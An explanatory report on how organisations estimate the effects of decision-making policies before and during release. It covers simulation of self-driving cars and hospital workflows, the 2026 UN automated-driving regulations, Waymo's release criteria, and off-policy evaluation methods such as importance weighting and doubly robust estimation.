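# Forecasting the effects of decision-making models before and during release

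## Decisions made by models and how to foresee their effects

A decision-making model is a computer program that takes in information about a case and returns a choice about it. Banks use such models to grant or refuse loans, hospitals use them to select patients for treatment, and software companies use them to build assistants that write messages and carry out tasks. Some models act alone, while others advise a judge, doctor or caseworker, who may overrule them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that over 60% of people in the United States live in places where courts use a risk score to help decide whether a defendant goes free before trial.

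The most direct way to learn how a model's decisions will affect people is to deploy it and observe the results, but this can harm them. Much of the research therefore looks for evidence that an organisation can gather earlier or at less risk.

### Policies and the people they affect

In this field, a policy is a learned or written rule that turns what an organisation knows about a case into a decision. It may be a neural network with billions of parameters or a one-line written instruction. A self-driving car's policy turns camera images into steering and braking. A hospital's policy may turn a scan and a blood test into a decision about whether to operate. Many American cities ranked homeless people for scarce housing with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that turns an hour's conversation with a caseworker into a score. The policy of a language-model agent, which is a language model that can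 operate other software, determines whether it answers, refuses, asks a question or runs a command, given a request and the conversation so far.

The candidate policy is the new one being considered, and the incumbent policy is the one in use now. The incumbent often involves no computer, as with a judge's discretion in a court without risk scores or a housing office's list of priority categories. Liu and colleagues stress comparing the two, because neither obvious faults nor impressive test results are enough to show whether a candidate is better than what it replaces.

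Stakeholders are everyone a policy's decisions can affect, including people who never chose to use it, such as a pedestrian in front of the car, a patient who waits longer because someone else got the bed, a family further down the housing list, or a stranger who receives an email written by an agent. Deployment risk is the harm that stakeholders may suffer because an organisation puts a policy to real use, measured by likelihood, severity and the number of people exposed. The number exposed can matter most. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations will probably include no such case, while 100 million conversations will include about a thousand.

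### The outcome that nobody sees

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Every decision made under any policy has the same problem, because we can observe only the outcome of the decision that was made, not the outcome of the alternative.

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment on a person u as the difference between Yₜ(u), the person's outcome with the treatment, and Y꜀(u), the same person's outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, and Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a child who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the standard one.

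Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that things stay the same between trials. That works for flicking a light switch on and off, because the room hardly changes in between, but patients and borrowers do change. The second is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on each individual. Some people get the treatment, others do not, and the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the estimate, provided that the groups were alike to begin with. Researchers usually make them alike by assigning people at random. Holland warned that both solutions rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

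An organisation's own records are seldom a random sample, because the policy in place at the time determined which outcomes were recorded. When a judge denies bail, no one finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court, so the records lack this outcome for the people whom judges distrusted most. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compared five ways of handling such cases in data from Pennsylvania's courts, and warned that models trained on records like these can feed old decisions back into new ones. Machine learning researchers call this problem selective labels, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists lending, admissions, health care and criminal justice among the fields that have it. Medical statisticians have long known a similar problem, verification bias, which arises because doctors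 order the definitive test only for some patients, and those patients are not typical. Begg and Greenes analysed it in 1983, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts.

The distortion can be large. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that screen for structural heart disease using an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the diagnosis requires an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about twenty times as much, so the developers know the true diagnosis only for patients whose doctors already suspected a problem.

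Suppose, for illustration, that the model catches 80% of diseased patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If 30% of the scanned patients have the disease, 77% of the model's alarms among them are correct. If 5% of all patients with an electrocardiogram have it, only 30% of the same model's alarms in that group are correct, because the disease is rarer there.

### Why accuracy does not show benefit

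Developers usually test a model by checking how closely its predictions match what happened in past cases that they kept out of its training. This test measures accuracy, but a hospital or a welfare office needs to know whether people will fare better once staff act on the predictions.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical case in which the two come apart completely. A medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and it keeps the therapy for patients with the best predicted survival. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours, however, respond better to radiation. The new policy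 withholds treatment from the patients whom it would have helped and continues it for those whom it does not help.

The centre's monitoring would not reveal this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two groups of equal size, and that under the old policy 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours lived six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60% for slow tumours but falls to 25% for fast ones. Because the model predicted that patients with fast tumours would do badly, their worse outcomes make it appear more accurate. A standard measure of accuracy, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, rises from 0.60 to 0.68, so the deployment looks like a success on a dashboard.

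van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, the property that of all patients to whom a model assigns a 30% risk, 30% do have the outcome. In their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated on the old records and stays so after people begin to act on it has been useless. Either it altered no decisions, or it altered them only where the treatment makes no difference. A drop in measured accuracy after release can therefore be good news, since a model that helps staff prevent bad outcomes makes its own warnings come out wrong.

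A related mistake is to assume that the people at highest risk would gain most from help. Liu and colleagues compare ranking people by how badly they would do without help with ranking them by how much help would change their outcome. The two rankings can differ because a patient at great risk may be beyond help. There can still be good moral reasons to put the neediest first, and Liu and colleagues ask only that organisations make the choice openly.

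Even a sound prediction has no effect until someone acts on it. *A Simulation-First Approach to AI Development* (Farrington, 2025) describes cases from health care. A model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may not help where intensive care has no free beds. A Google tool that screened for diabetic eye disease performed poorly in Thai clinics because many of the scans nurses took were too low in quality for it to read. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers.

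The evidence from education is mixed. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils, but a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The Georgia State result is stronger evidence about effects because the trial was randomised, while the Wisconsin study was observational. However, the trial tested a whole advising programme rather than predictions alone.

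### The value of a policy

The quantity that an organisation would most like to know about a candidate is its value: the average outcome if the policy made every decision. In symbols,

V(π) = E[ Y(π(X)) ]

Here π is the policy, X is the information about a case, and π(X) is the policy's decision given that information. Y(d) is the outcome that would follow from decision d, and E is the average over all the cases the organisation will meet. If the policy sometimes chooses at random, the average also covers those random choices. A candidate policy improves on the incumbent if its value is higher when Y measures something good, such as survival, or lower when Y measures a harm.

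Most of what the formula refers to is missing from the records. Wherever the candidate would decide differently from the incumbent, nobody saw the outcome Y(π(X)). The formula also gives an average, which can improve while one group fares worse. It assumes that a decision about one person does not alter the outcome of another, which fails when beds or houses are scarce, and that people go on behaving as before once the policy is in force.

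### A hospital as a running example

To make the later arguments easier to compare, this report uses the example of an invented hospital that sees 10,000 emergency patients a month. Some would benefit from early review by a specialist, but there are too few specialists to see everyone. Under the incumbent rule, the hospital reviews all patients who are plainly ill, none who are plainly well, and one in five borderline patients, chosen by lot. Each month 50 patients, or 0.5%, suffer a missed serious deterioration, meaning that their condition worsens badly and staff notice too late. If Y is 1 for these patients and 0 for everyone else, the value of the incumbent rule is 0.005, and lower is better.

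The candidate model uses each patient's vital signs, test results and history to decide who gets the review. Ten fewer patients a month come to harm if its value is 0.004, and ten more if it is 0.006. The hospital wants to know which value the model has before using it to decide about any patient.

The hospital chose at random which borderline patients saw a specialist, so it can compare those who did with those who did not and estimate how much the review helps such patients on average. It can't make this comparison for plainly ill patients, because all of them got the review. Suppose a model is trained on the hospital's records, in which patients with chest pain always saw a specialist and, as a result, rarely deteriorated. The model would learn that chest pain goes with low risk. That is accurate for the records, but cancelling the reviews because of it would be dangerous.

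Real hospitals face much the same choice, and the evidence does not settle it. Many wards already use early-warning scores that add up a patient's vital signs. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that a Cochrane review found no consistent benefit to patients from combining such scores with rapid-response teams. Newer models may do better. In the trial *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, care guided by an AI risk score was associated with fewer cardiac arrests on general wards and fewer deaths in hospital. The trial was not randomised, so other differences between the groups could account for part of that.

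### What evidence is enough

The dispute is over what an organisation must know before it exposes real people to a candidate policy. Five answers are current.

- Try the candidate in a simulator first, a computer model of the setting in which it will act. Developers of self-driving cars tend to say this, as does Farrington, a health data scientist, who would run the simulation before anyone even builds the model.
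- Estimate the candidate's value from records of past decisions, giving more weight to old cases in which the incumbent happened to do what the candidate would do. Statisticians and researchers in causal inference favour this approach.
- Replay real conversations from an earlier model's users and let the unreleased model write the next reply. This answer comes from developers of language models, among them Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, who work at OpenAI.
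- Release the policy in stages, perhaps after a period in which it runs on live cases and nobody sees its output, and widen its use only while the results stay acceptable. Engineers of online services work this way, and so do clinical trialists such as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, whose planned trial has groups of patients' caregivers go over to the new system at different times, in random order.
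- Obtain the agreement of the people affected, or at least give them a real say, before testing anything on them or on models of them. Scholars of participation and public accountability tend to hold this view. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, ask for the say: when a government draws on a simulated population, the communities it represents should help to design and check the simulation and have a formal chance to contest how officials interpret the results.

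Few practitioners rely on only one of these methods. Joshi and colleagues recommend that hospitals choose a model using past records and silent running, then test it in a randomised trial and keep monitoring patients' outcomes afterwards. Williams and colleagues consider replayed conversations a better guide than traditional stress tests to how often a model will misbehave, but they still call stress tests crucial for rare and severe failures.

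Researchers disagree about which steps an organisation may leave out. Farrington accepts that a company can test an advertisement or a product recommendation directly on live users, but objects to doing so where mistakes have serious consequences. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that the best evidence that a medical model is safe to use is a trial that gives it to some caregivers, chosen at random, and not to others. Even if the model is accurate on old data, they hold that a hospital still has to find out what happens to patients when it is used. Luo and colleagues doubt that technical checks can catch every harmful error in a simulation, because the outcomes needed to check it often never happened. They would not let a government simulate people who had no part in designing, checking and interpreting the simulation, however sophisticated the simulator.

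## The case for testing in a simulator first

In a simulator, an engineer can test what a self-driving car does when a child runs out from behind a parked van, which would be too dangerous to stage on a street. She can repeat the test ten thousand times, with the child faster or slower, at dusk or in rain. She can also stage events that a real car might meet once in several years.

A simulator can also repeat a scene exactly. No two real journeys are alike, so when new software does better than old software on the road, the cause may be lighter traffic. In a simulator, the engineer can run both versions from identical conditions, down to the random numbers that determine when another driver brakes. She then sees both outcomes for the same case, which Holland showed to be impossible in real life. However, both outcomes come from a model of the case, and that model may be wrong.

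A simulator can also cover decisions an organisation has never made. The invented hospital has no records of plainly ill patients who went without a specialist's review, but a simulation can still include such patients if its builders know from another source how they fare.

The case for simulation does not require simulators to be accurate in every respect. If a candidate driving policy keeps hitting simulated pedestrians in a scene that engineers understand well, it probably has a fault, and the team can correct it before the car drives near people. Passing a candidate takes more trust in the simulator than failing one, and the dispute is mostly about whether good results in a simulator are a reason to put a policy to real use. The answer depends on what the simulator contains.

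### Inside a driving simulator

A full driving simulator has five main parts.

- The scene holds the road, buildings, weather and light, together with the physics that determines how a car of a given weight brakes on a wet surface.
- The sensor models turn the scene into what the car's cameras, radar and laser scanners would register, including glare, noise and blind spots.
- The other road users are drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, each with a position, a speed and some rule for what to do next.
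- The policy is the software under test. Ideally it is the same code that will run in the real car.
- The measure of harm turns what happened into numbers, such as whether there was a collision, at what speed, and how likely it was to injure someone.

The program advances in small steps, perhaps ten for each simulated second. At each step, the sensor models produce readings, the policy sets the steering and braking, the physics model moves the car, and the other road users move too. The program then checks for a collision.

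Developers often leave parts out of a simulation to save computing time. Many tests skip the sensors and give the policy a perfect list of nearby objects. This works for studying how a car merges into traffic, but it can't reveal that the car would mistake a white lorry for the sky. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London, who works for the simulation software company rFpro, accepts simpler simulators for some tasks but wants the most accurate available for serious safety decisions. rFpro has checked its lighting, fog and cloud models against theory, and its camera model against both theory and experiment. Checking against experiment is stronger, because the theory may leave out something that happens in real fog.

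### Recorded traffic and simulated traffic

The other road users are the hardest part to model. The simplest solution is to replay a recording of real traffic, in which everyone else moves exactly as they did on the day and only the car under test can act differently. The replay then includes all the odd things that people do.

Replay can give wrong results when the candidate departs from the recording. Suppose the original car drove over a plastic bag at 50 km/h with a van 20 metres behind it, and the candidate brakes hard instead. The recorded van cannot slow down, so it hits the stopped car about two and a half seconds later, and the simulator counts a crash that an attentive van driver would have avoided. Replay can also hide danger. If a pedestrian in the recording waited because the original car was moving fast, the pedestrian will still wait when the candidate slows down, although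 a real one might have stepped into the road.

The alternative is to simulate road users who react. A simple driver model keeps a set distance from the car in front and brakes when the gap closes. More elaborate models learn from recordings of human driving. Reactive models avoid the problem of traffic that ignores the candidate, but they rely on assumptions about how people behave. If the simulated drivers are too alert, they will avoid crashes that real drivers would not, and the estimated crash rate will be too low.

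Recorded traffic is therefore most reliable for the first moments of a scene, before the candidate has done anything very different from what was recorded. Longer tests, and tests of manoeuvres that depend on negotiation, such as merging, need road users who respond to the candidate.

### Counting rare crashes

Suppose a policy crashes once per million miles. Even in a perfect simulator, a short test will say little about that rate, because it will contain few crashes or none. If crashes happen independently of one another, the relative error of the estimated rate is about

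1 / √(r × m)

where r is the true number of crashes per mile and m is the number of miles simulated. After 100 million miles the expected number of crashes is 100, its typical variation is the square root of 100, or 10, and the relative error is about 10%. To reduce the error to 1%, the engineers would need 10,000 crashes and 10 billion miles.

A thousand simulated cars averaging 30 miles an hour would take about four and a half months to cover 100 million miles in real time. More computers, or a simulator that runs faster than real time, would shorten the time. Companies can't do either on real roads, where proving safety by mileage alone can take impractically long.

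Most simulated miles are uneventful, so engineers often oversample the dangerous ones and correct for it afterwards, a method known as importance sampling. They give each simulated mile a weight w, its probability in real driving divided by its probability in the simulation. The estimate is

crashes per mile = (1/n) × Σ wᵢCᵢ

where n is the number of simulated miles and Cᵢ is 1 if mile i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not.

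In an invented example, one mile in 1,000 contains a cyclist swerving around an open car door. One in 1,000 of those miles ends in a crash, and other miles never do, so the rate is again one crash per million miles. The engineers put the cyclist into half the simulated miles. In 200,000 miles, they meet the cyclist 100,000 times and see about 100 crashes. To correct for the extra cyclists, they give each crash a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The 100 crashes then count as 0.2 of a crash in 200,000 miles, or one per million miles. The error is still about 10%, but the test needs 500 times fewer miles.

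The saving depends on knowing how often the cyclist swerves. If it happens in one mile in 500, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and the simulated results won't reveal the mistake because the 10% error covers only random sampling variation. The frequency may also depend on the policy. A car that follows others closely will get into more emergencies than the human drivers whose journeys were used to estimate the frequency.

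Oversampling can also draw effort away from dangers that nobody foresaw, such as scenes that human drivers find easy but where software may fail. Suppose that ordinary miles, which the engineers thought safe, produce one crash per two million miles, perhaps because the software misreads an unusual road sign. The true total is then 1.5 crashes per million miles. The test contains only 100,000 ordinary miles, so there is a 95% chance that it will include no such crash and the engineers will report about 1.0 crashes per million miles. If one occurs, it has a weight of almost 2 and raises the estimate to about 11. Engineers can guard against this by keeping a large sample of ordinary driving and looking for single crashes that dominate the result.

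### How a simulator earns trust

Engineers usually begin with verification, which tests whether the code correctly solves the intended equations. A car braking steadily at 7 metres per second squared from 50 km/h should stop in just under 14 metres, so if the simulated car takes 20, the code has a bug. They also halve the length of the time steps and rerun the simulation. If the crash rate changes much, the original rate was partly the result of numerical error.

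They then fit the model to data by adjusting the grip of the tyres, the noise in the cameras or the reaction times of drivers until simulated runs resemble recorded ones. A close fit at this stage is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any recordings, sometimes for the wrong reasons.

The stronger test uses data that played no part in the fitting. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European consumers, describes how an outside body can run such a test in its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*. A manufacturer uses simulation to predict its car's results across a grid of test conditions. Euro NCAP picks cells of the grid at random, runs those tests with a real car and compares the measurements with the simulated data. Since the manufacturer can't know which cells will be picked,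 it gains little by perfecting the model for a few of them.

Under the protocol, a manufacturer may be able to simulate again if the comparison fails. But once it has used the physical results to adjust its model, only new physical tests can show whether the new version predicts any better.

Finally, engineers have to state how uncertain the answer is. If they don't know whether drivers in a certain town react in 0.8 or 1.5 seconds, they run the simulation across the whole range. If the crash rate then varies from 0.6 to 2.0 per million miles, they need to measure reaction times, because simulating another billion miles won't narrow that range.

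Trust earned this way applies to a particular use. A model that predicts braking on dry roads may fail on ice, and a software update can make earlier checks unreliable. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the European Union's general law on vehicle approval, requires manufacturers to report changes to a model or its software that are likely to invalidate its validation report. The approval authority may then demand a new validation.

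These checks are weakest for rare events, where simulation is most useful. There are many recordings of ordinary braking but very few of a child appearing in front of a car at the last moment. Track tests with dummies can partly fill this gap by showing how the car brakes and what its sensors detect, but a dummy can't reproduce the behavior of a child who panics or changes their mind. For the rarest scenes, engineers have to infer that the whole simulation is accurate from the parts they have checked, so a reality gap can go unnoticed. Luo and colleagues raise the same doubt about simulations in government.

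### The 2026 UN driving regulations

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. The regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, published by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the two have the same technical requirements but enter law by different routes.

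Under Regulation No. 185, countries recognise one another's approvals of vehicle types. The regulation enters into force only for countries that have not objected or declined to apply it, according to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. The global regulation works through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of the global regulation and must give written reasons if it decides it cannot.

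The rules cover systems that do all of the driving under defined conditions, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Other regulations cover systems that only assist a driver. An automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and road trials, and that their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

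London describes those criteria as they stood in the draft, before the final amendments. For each toolchain, meaning the set of linked programs that make up a simulator, the manufacturer has to describe

- the uses for which it is suitable, and its limitations,
- the assumptions in it and the sources of uncertainty,
- the estimated numerical error,
- the results of validation tests, with an explanation of any mismatch between simulated and real results.

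The draft set no minimum level of realism. A simulator's quality had to be in proportion to the risk, so evidence about a high-speed collision would need a better simulator than evidence about parking. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would add a separate paragraph on documenting the scope and limits of every toolchain. An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance, in the version on EUR-Lex, had an annex of principles for judging virtual toolchains.

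Much depends on the assessors. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

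Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors go beyond the tests a manufacturer submits by asking for different starting conditions or weather, within what the toolchain can handle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission proposal would also let them run confirmatory tests virtually. These virtual tests can reveal that a manufacturer picked easy scenes, but an error in the simulator would affect the assessor's tests too, so track and road tests are needed to find it.

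Nobody has settled how accurate a simulator must be. London suspects that the draft named no threshold because accuracy depends heavily on how a user sets up the simulator. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports on a May 2026 workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules. The participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

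### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the questions it asks before approving new software, a new vehicle or a new area. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, lists twelve criteria, four of which explicitly mention simulation.

| Criterion | What reviewers want to know | Simulation mentioned |
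|---|---|---|
| System safety | Have engineers identified the hazards and reduced those above the risk target? | |
| Cybersecurity | How likely is an attack to succeed, and how much harm could it do? | |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements have not passed their checks, and how risky are they? | |
| Collision avoidance testing | When others cause a conflict, does the car do as well as a reference driver? | |
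| Predicted collision risk | How many collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, compared with humans? | Simulated variants of collisions and near misses |
| Impeded progress | How often does the car stop improperly, slow down or get stranded? | |
| Rules of the road | Does it obey traffic law at the target rate? | Rates may come from simulated deployments |
| Vulnerable road users | How does it behave near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists? | |
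| High-severity assessment | Have engineers covered the scenes most likely to injure, and are new ones still turning up? | |
| Conservative severity estimates | What is the worst plausible result of each reported bug? | Virtual tests are one source of bugs |
| Risk management | Where does expected behaviour fall short of what was intended? | Expectations may come from simulation |
| Field safety | Are cars in service revealing new dangers? | |

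Internally, Waymo compares its collision avoidance with that of a modeled human driver who is sober and always has their eyes on the conflict. This standard is demanding because many real drivers are tired or looking at a phone.

Simulation matters most in the fifth criterion. Waymo combines actual collisions with simulations of how recorded collisions and near misses could have gone differently. If a test driver took the wheel just before an impact, engineers can simulate what the software would have done without the driver. They learn more from each near miss this way than they would from a count of crashes. The method needs a stock of real near misses, which Waymo has because its cars have already driven so far. A company without a fleet would have to invent more of the scenarios it simulates.

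Favarò and colleagues say that no single method can establish safety. Waymo's reviewers consider the criteria together, and a safety board makes the final decision. The board can also limit the number of miles, choose the cities and release the software gradually. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the company checks its predictions against results from the road.

The criteria usefully describe what a serious developer looks at, but the paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell how low the predicted collision rate must be or whether a given release deserved to pass.

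### Virtual diabetes patients in place of animals

The best-known success of simulation in medicine is in type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. Too little insulin lets glucose build up in the blood, and too much can make it fall dangerously low. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump, and its policy is the algorithm that sets the dose. Developers once had to test such algorithms on animals before testing them on people.

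In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, described its 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of numbers in equations that track glucose and insulin through the body. In outline,

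change in glucose = release by the liver + absorption from food − use by tissues − loss in urine

Insulin reduces the first term and increases the third, by amounts that differ between patients. The simulator also includes the glucose sensor's errors and the pump's limits, so an algorithm has to work with imperfect readings, as it would with a real patient.

Several things made the FDA's decision possible. Researchers had given about 200 healthy volunteers meals containing traceable forms of glucose, so they could measure separately how fast glucose entered and left the blood. The question was also narrow: whether an algorithm that receives readings and gives insulin keeps glucose within a safe range. Animal testing was a weak alternative because a few dogs or pigs do not resemble a human population. A child may respond to insulin very differently from an adult, and the virtual patients could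 at least represent that difference.

Comparable measurements from people with type 1 diabetes were scarce, so the developers had to adapt what they had learned from healthy volunteers. In 2013 they produced a revised version that better described what happens when glucose falls too low, the condition a dosing algorithm most needs to avoid.

The simulator did not replace trials in people. The FDA had accepted it as a substitute for only one step in the testing sequence, and for one kind of treatment. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. They saw simulation as a way to reject poor algorithms and test the rest under extreme conditions. The first human studies of algorithms tested this way were medically supervised.

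### Simulating a hospital's work

The invented hospital has a different problem from the diabetes researchers, because its model only recommends that a patient see a specialist, and the benefit depends on whether one is free. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that simulating the flow of patients and staff can reveal such shortages before a clinical trial.

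One common tool is discrete event simulation. The program keeps a list of events, such as a patient's arrival, a test result or the end of a review, and jumps from one to the next. Simulated patients take up beds and staff time, and wait when none are free. Another tool is the agent-based model, in which each simulated nurse, doctor or patient follows their own rules. Some researchers now use language models to play these people, which raises the question of how well the models imitate real staff and patients.

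A small calculation shows what such a simulation can reveal. Suppose the hospital has one specialist on duty, who completes three reviews an hour on average, and the incumbent rule sends two patients an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait in hours is

a / (s × (s − a))

where a is the number of patients arriving per hour and s is the number the specialist can see. The wait is 2/(3 × 1) hours, or 40 minutes. Now let the candidate flag 2.7 patients an hour, because it catches more people at risk. The wait becomes 2.7/(3 × 0.3) hours, or three hours. An increase of about a third in referrals has made the queue more than four times as long, and the sickest patients may be in it.

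The hospital could use a fuller simulation to try remedies such as a higher threshold for alarms, a second specialist at night or a queue that puts the most urgent cases first, all without changing anyone's care. Farrington's argument for simulating before building a model is persuasive here, because the hospital might discover that it is short of staff rather than predictions.

Research on such tests is still scarce. Dorosan and colleagues set out to review studies that simulate clinical work to evaluate decision aids, excluding those that report only accuracy. By April 2024 they had selected 21 articles.

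A workflow simulation can use timetables and staffing records to estimate who waits and for how long. The hospital has to supply figures for how many patients come to harm during a three-hour wait and how many an early review would save, because these can't be worked out from the queue. The figures can come from a trial or from the outcomes of its past patients.

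## The case for judging a policy from past decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses an organisation's records of past decisions to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed, even though another policy made those decisions. The records show what real people did and what happened to them, including reactions that modellers might not have anticipated, whereas the builders of a simulator have to specify how drivers brake or how quickly patients get worse. The evaluation exposes nobody to the candidate policy, and the same records can be used to evaluate many candidates.

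In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2016) consider judging a policy from past decisions critical when trying it out would be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. This is often the case in medicine and public policy.

The method works best where the incumbent policy made some decisions at random, as the invented hospital did with its lottery among borderline patients. If the candidate policy would review all of those patients, the outcomes of those who happened to get a review can be used to estimate how the others would have fared with one.

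### Weighting past cases

Let μ be the incumbent policy, dᵢ the decision it took in case i, xᵢ the information it had, and Yᵢ the outcome. The importance-weighted estimate of the candidate's value is

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢYᵢ, where wᵢ = π(dᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(dᵢ|xᵢ)

The weight on each recorded decision is the candidate policy's probability of making that decision divided by the incumbent policy's. Engineers use the same weighting to correct for oversampling dangerous miles in a driving simulator.

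To see why the estimate is unbiased, take all the patients with the same information x. The incumbent takes decision d for a share μ(d|x) of them, so their weighted outcomes average

Σ μ(d|x) × [π(d|x) / μ(d|x)] × E[Y(d)|x] = Σ π(d|x) × E[Y(d)|x]

with both sums running over the possible decisions. The incumbent's probabilities cancel, leaving the average outcome under the candidate. Averaging over all values of x gives V(π).

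"Unbiased" means only that the estimate would be right on average over many sets of records, and even that requires three conditions. The incumbent must sometimes have made each decision the candidate would make (overlap). The analyst must know the incumbent's probabilities. Among patients with the same recorded information, the choice of decision must have been unrelated to how they would fare.

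Suppose a hospital had 100 borderline patients and chose 20 of them at random for review, while the candidate would review all 100. Each reviewed patient gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and the other 80 get a weight of 0 because the candidate would have reviewed them too. The estimated rate of harm is 0% if none of the 20 came to harm, 5% if one did, and 10% if two did. A single bad outcome therefore moves the estimate by five percentage points, in a hospital where only 0.5% of all patients suffer a missed deterioration.

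Adding more records makes the estimate more accurate, but only slowly. Suppose that 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 monthly patients are borderline, and that 1% of them would come to harm if specialists reviewed them all. The hospital would need records from about 50,000 borderline patients, or about two years of data, to reduce the estimate's typical error to a tenth of a percentage point.

### Ten decisions in a row

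Many policies make a series of decisions about the same person, and the weights for those decisions multiply. Suppose the incumbent has a one-in-five chance of reviewing a patient on each of ten days, while the candidate would review the patient every day. A patient who got all ten reviews has a weight of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, but only one patient in 9.8 million would have such a record. The estimated harm is zero if the data include no such patient, and far too high if they include one who came to harm. Jiang and Li warn that the variance of these estimates can easily grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

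One remedy is to weight each day's outcome only by the decisions made up to that day. Harm on the third day then gets a weight of at most 125. This does not help when the only outcome is whether the patient was alive at the end.

Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) describes how the estimate starts as the outcome under the incumbent when there is only one record, then moves towards the candidate's value as records accumulate. An organisation with little data may therefore conclude that the candidate is about as good as the incumbent, even if it is better or worse.

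### Predicting the missing outcomes

Analysts can also use the records to fit a model that predicts the outcome q̂(x, d) for a patient with information x after decision d. They then average the model's predictions for the decisions the candidate would take. These estimates vary much less from one set of records to another, because no single patient has a huge weight.

However, this again relies on an invented model of the world. Hanna and colleagues identify two sources of error. If the records contain no example of a decision in a given situation, the analyst has to assume what would have followed. And if the model can't represent the true relationship, the error remains no matter how much data is collected. Jiang and Li add that analysts generally can't tell from the data how large this error is.

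The doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches. It starts with the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ [ q̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + wᵢ × (Yᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, dᵢ)) ]

Suppose that 10 of the 100 borderline patients are frail. The model predicts that, with a review, 20% of frail patients and none of the others come to harm. The 20 patients picked by lot would include about two frail patients on average, but here they include four, one of whom came to harm. Plain weighting gives 5%. The model alone gives 2%, because it predicts harm to two patients in 100. It predicts 0.8 cases of harm among the four frail patients picked, but there was one, an excess of 0.2. Multiplied by the weight of 5, this excess adds one patient in 100, so the doubly robust estimate is 3%. Unlike plain weighting, this estimate adjusts for the high number of frail patients picked.

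The word "doubly" refers to cases where the incumbent's probabilities are also unknown, as when doctors decided who got a review. The analyst then has to model the doctors' choices as well as the outcomes. In large samples the estimate is right if either model is right, but there is no such assurance if both are wrong. If the model of choices is right, the weighted corrections cancel the outcome model's errors on average. If the outcome model is right, the errors Yᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, dᵢ) average zero whatever their weights.

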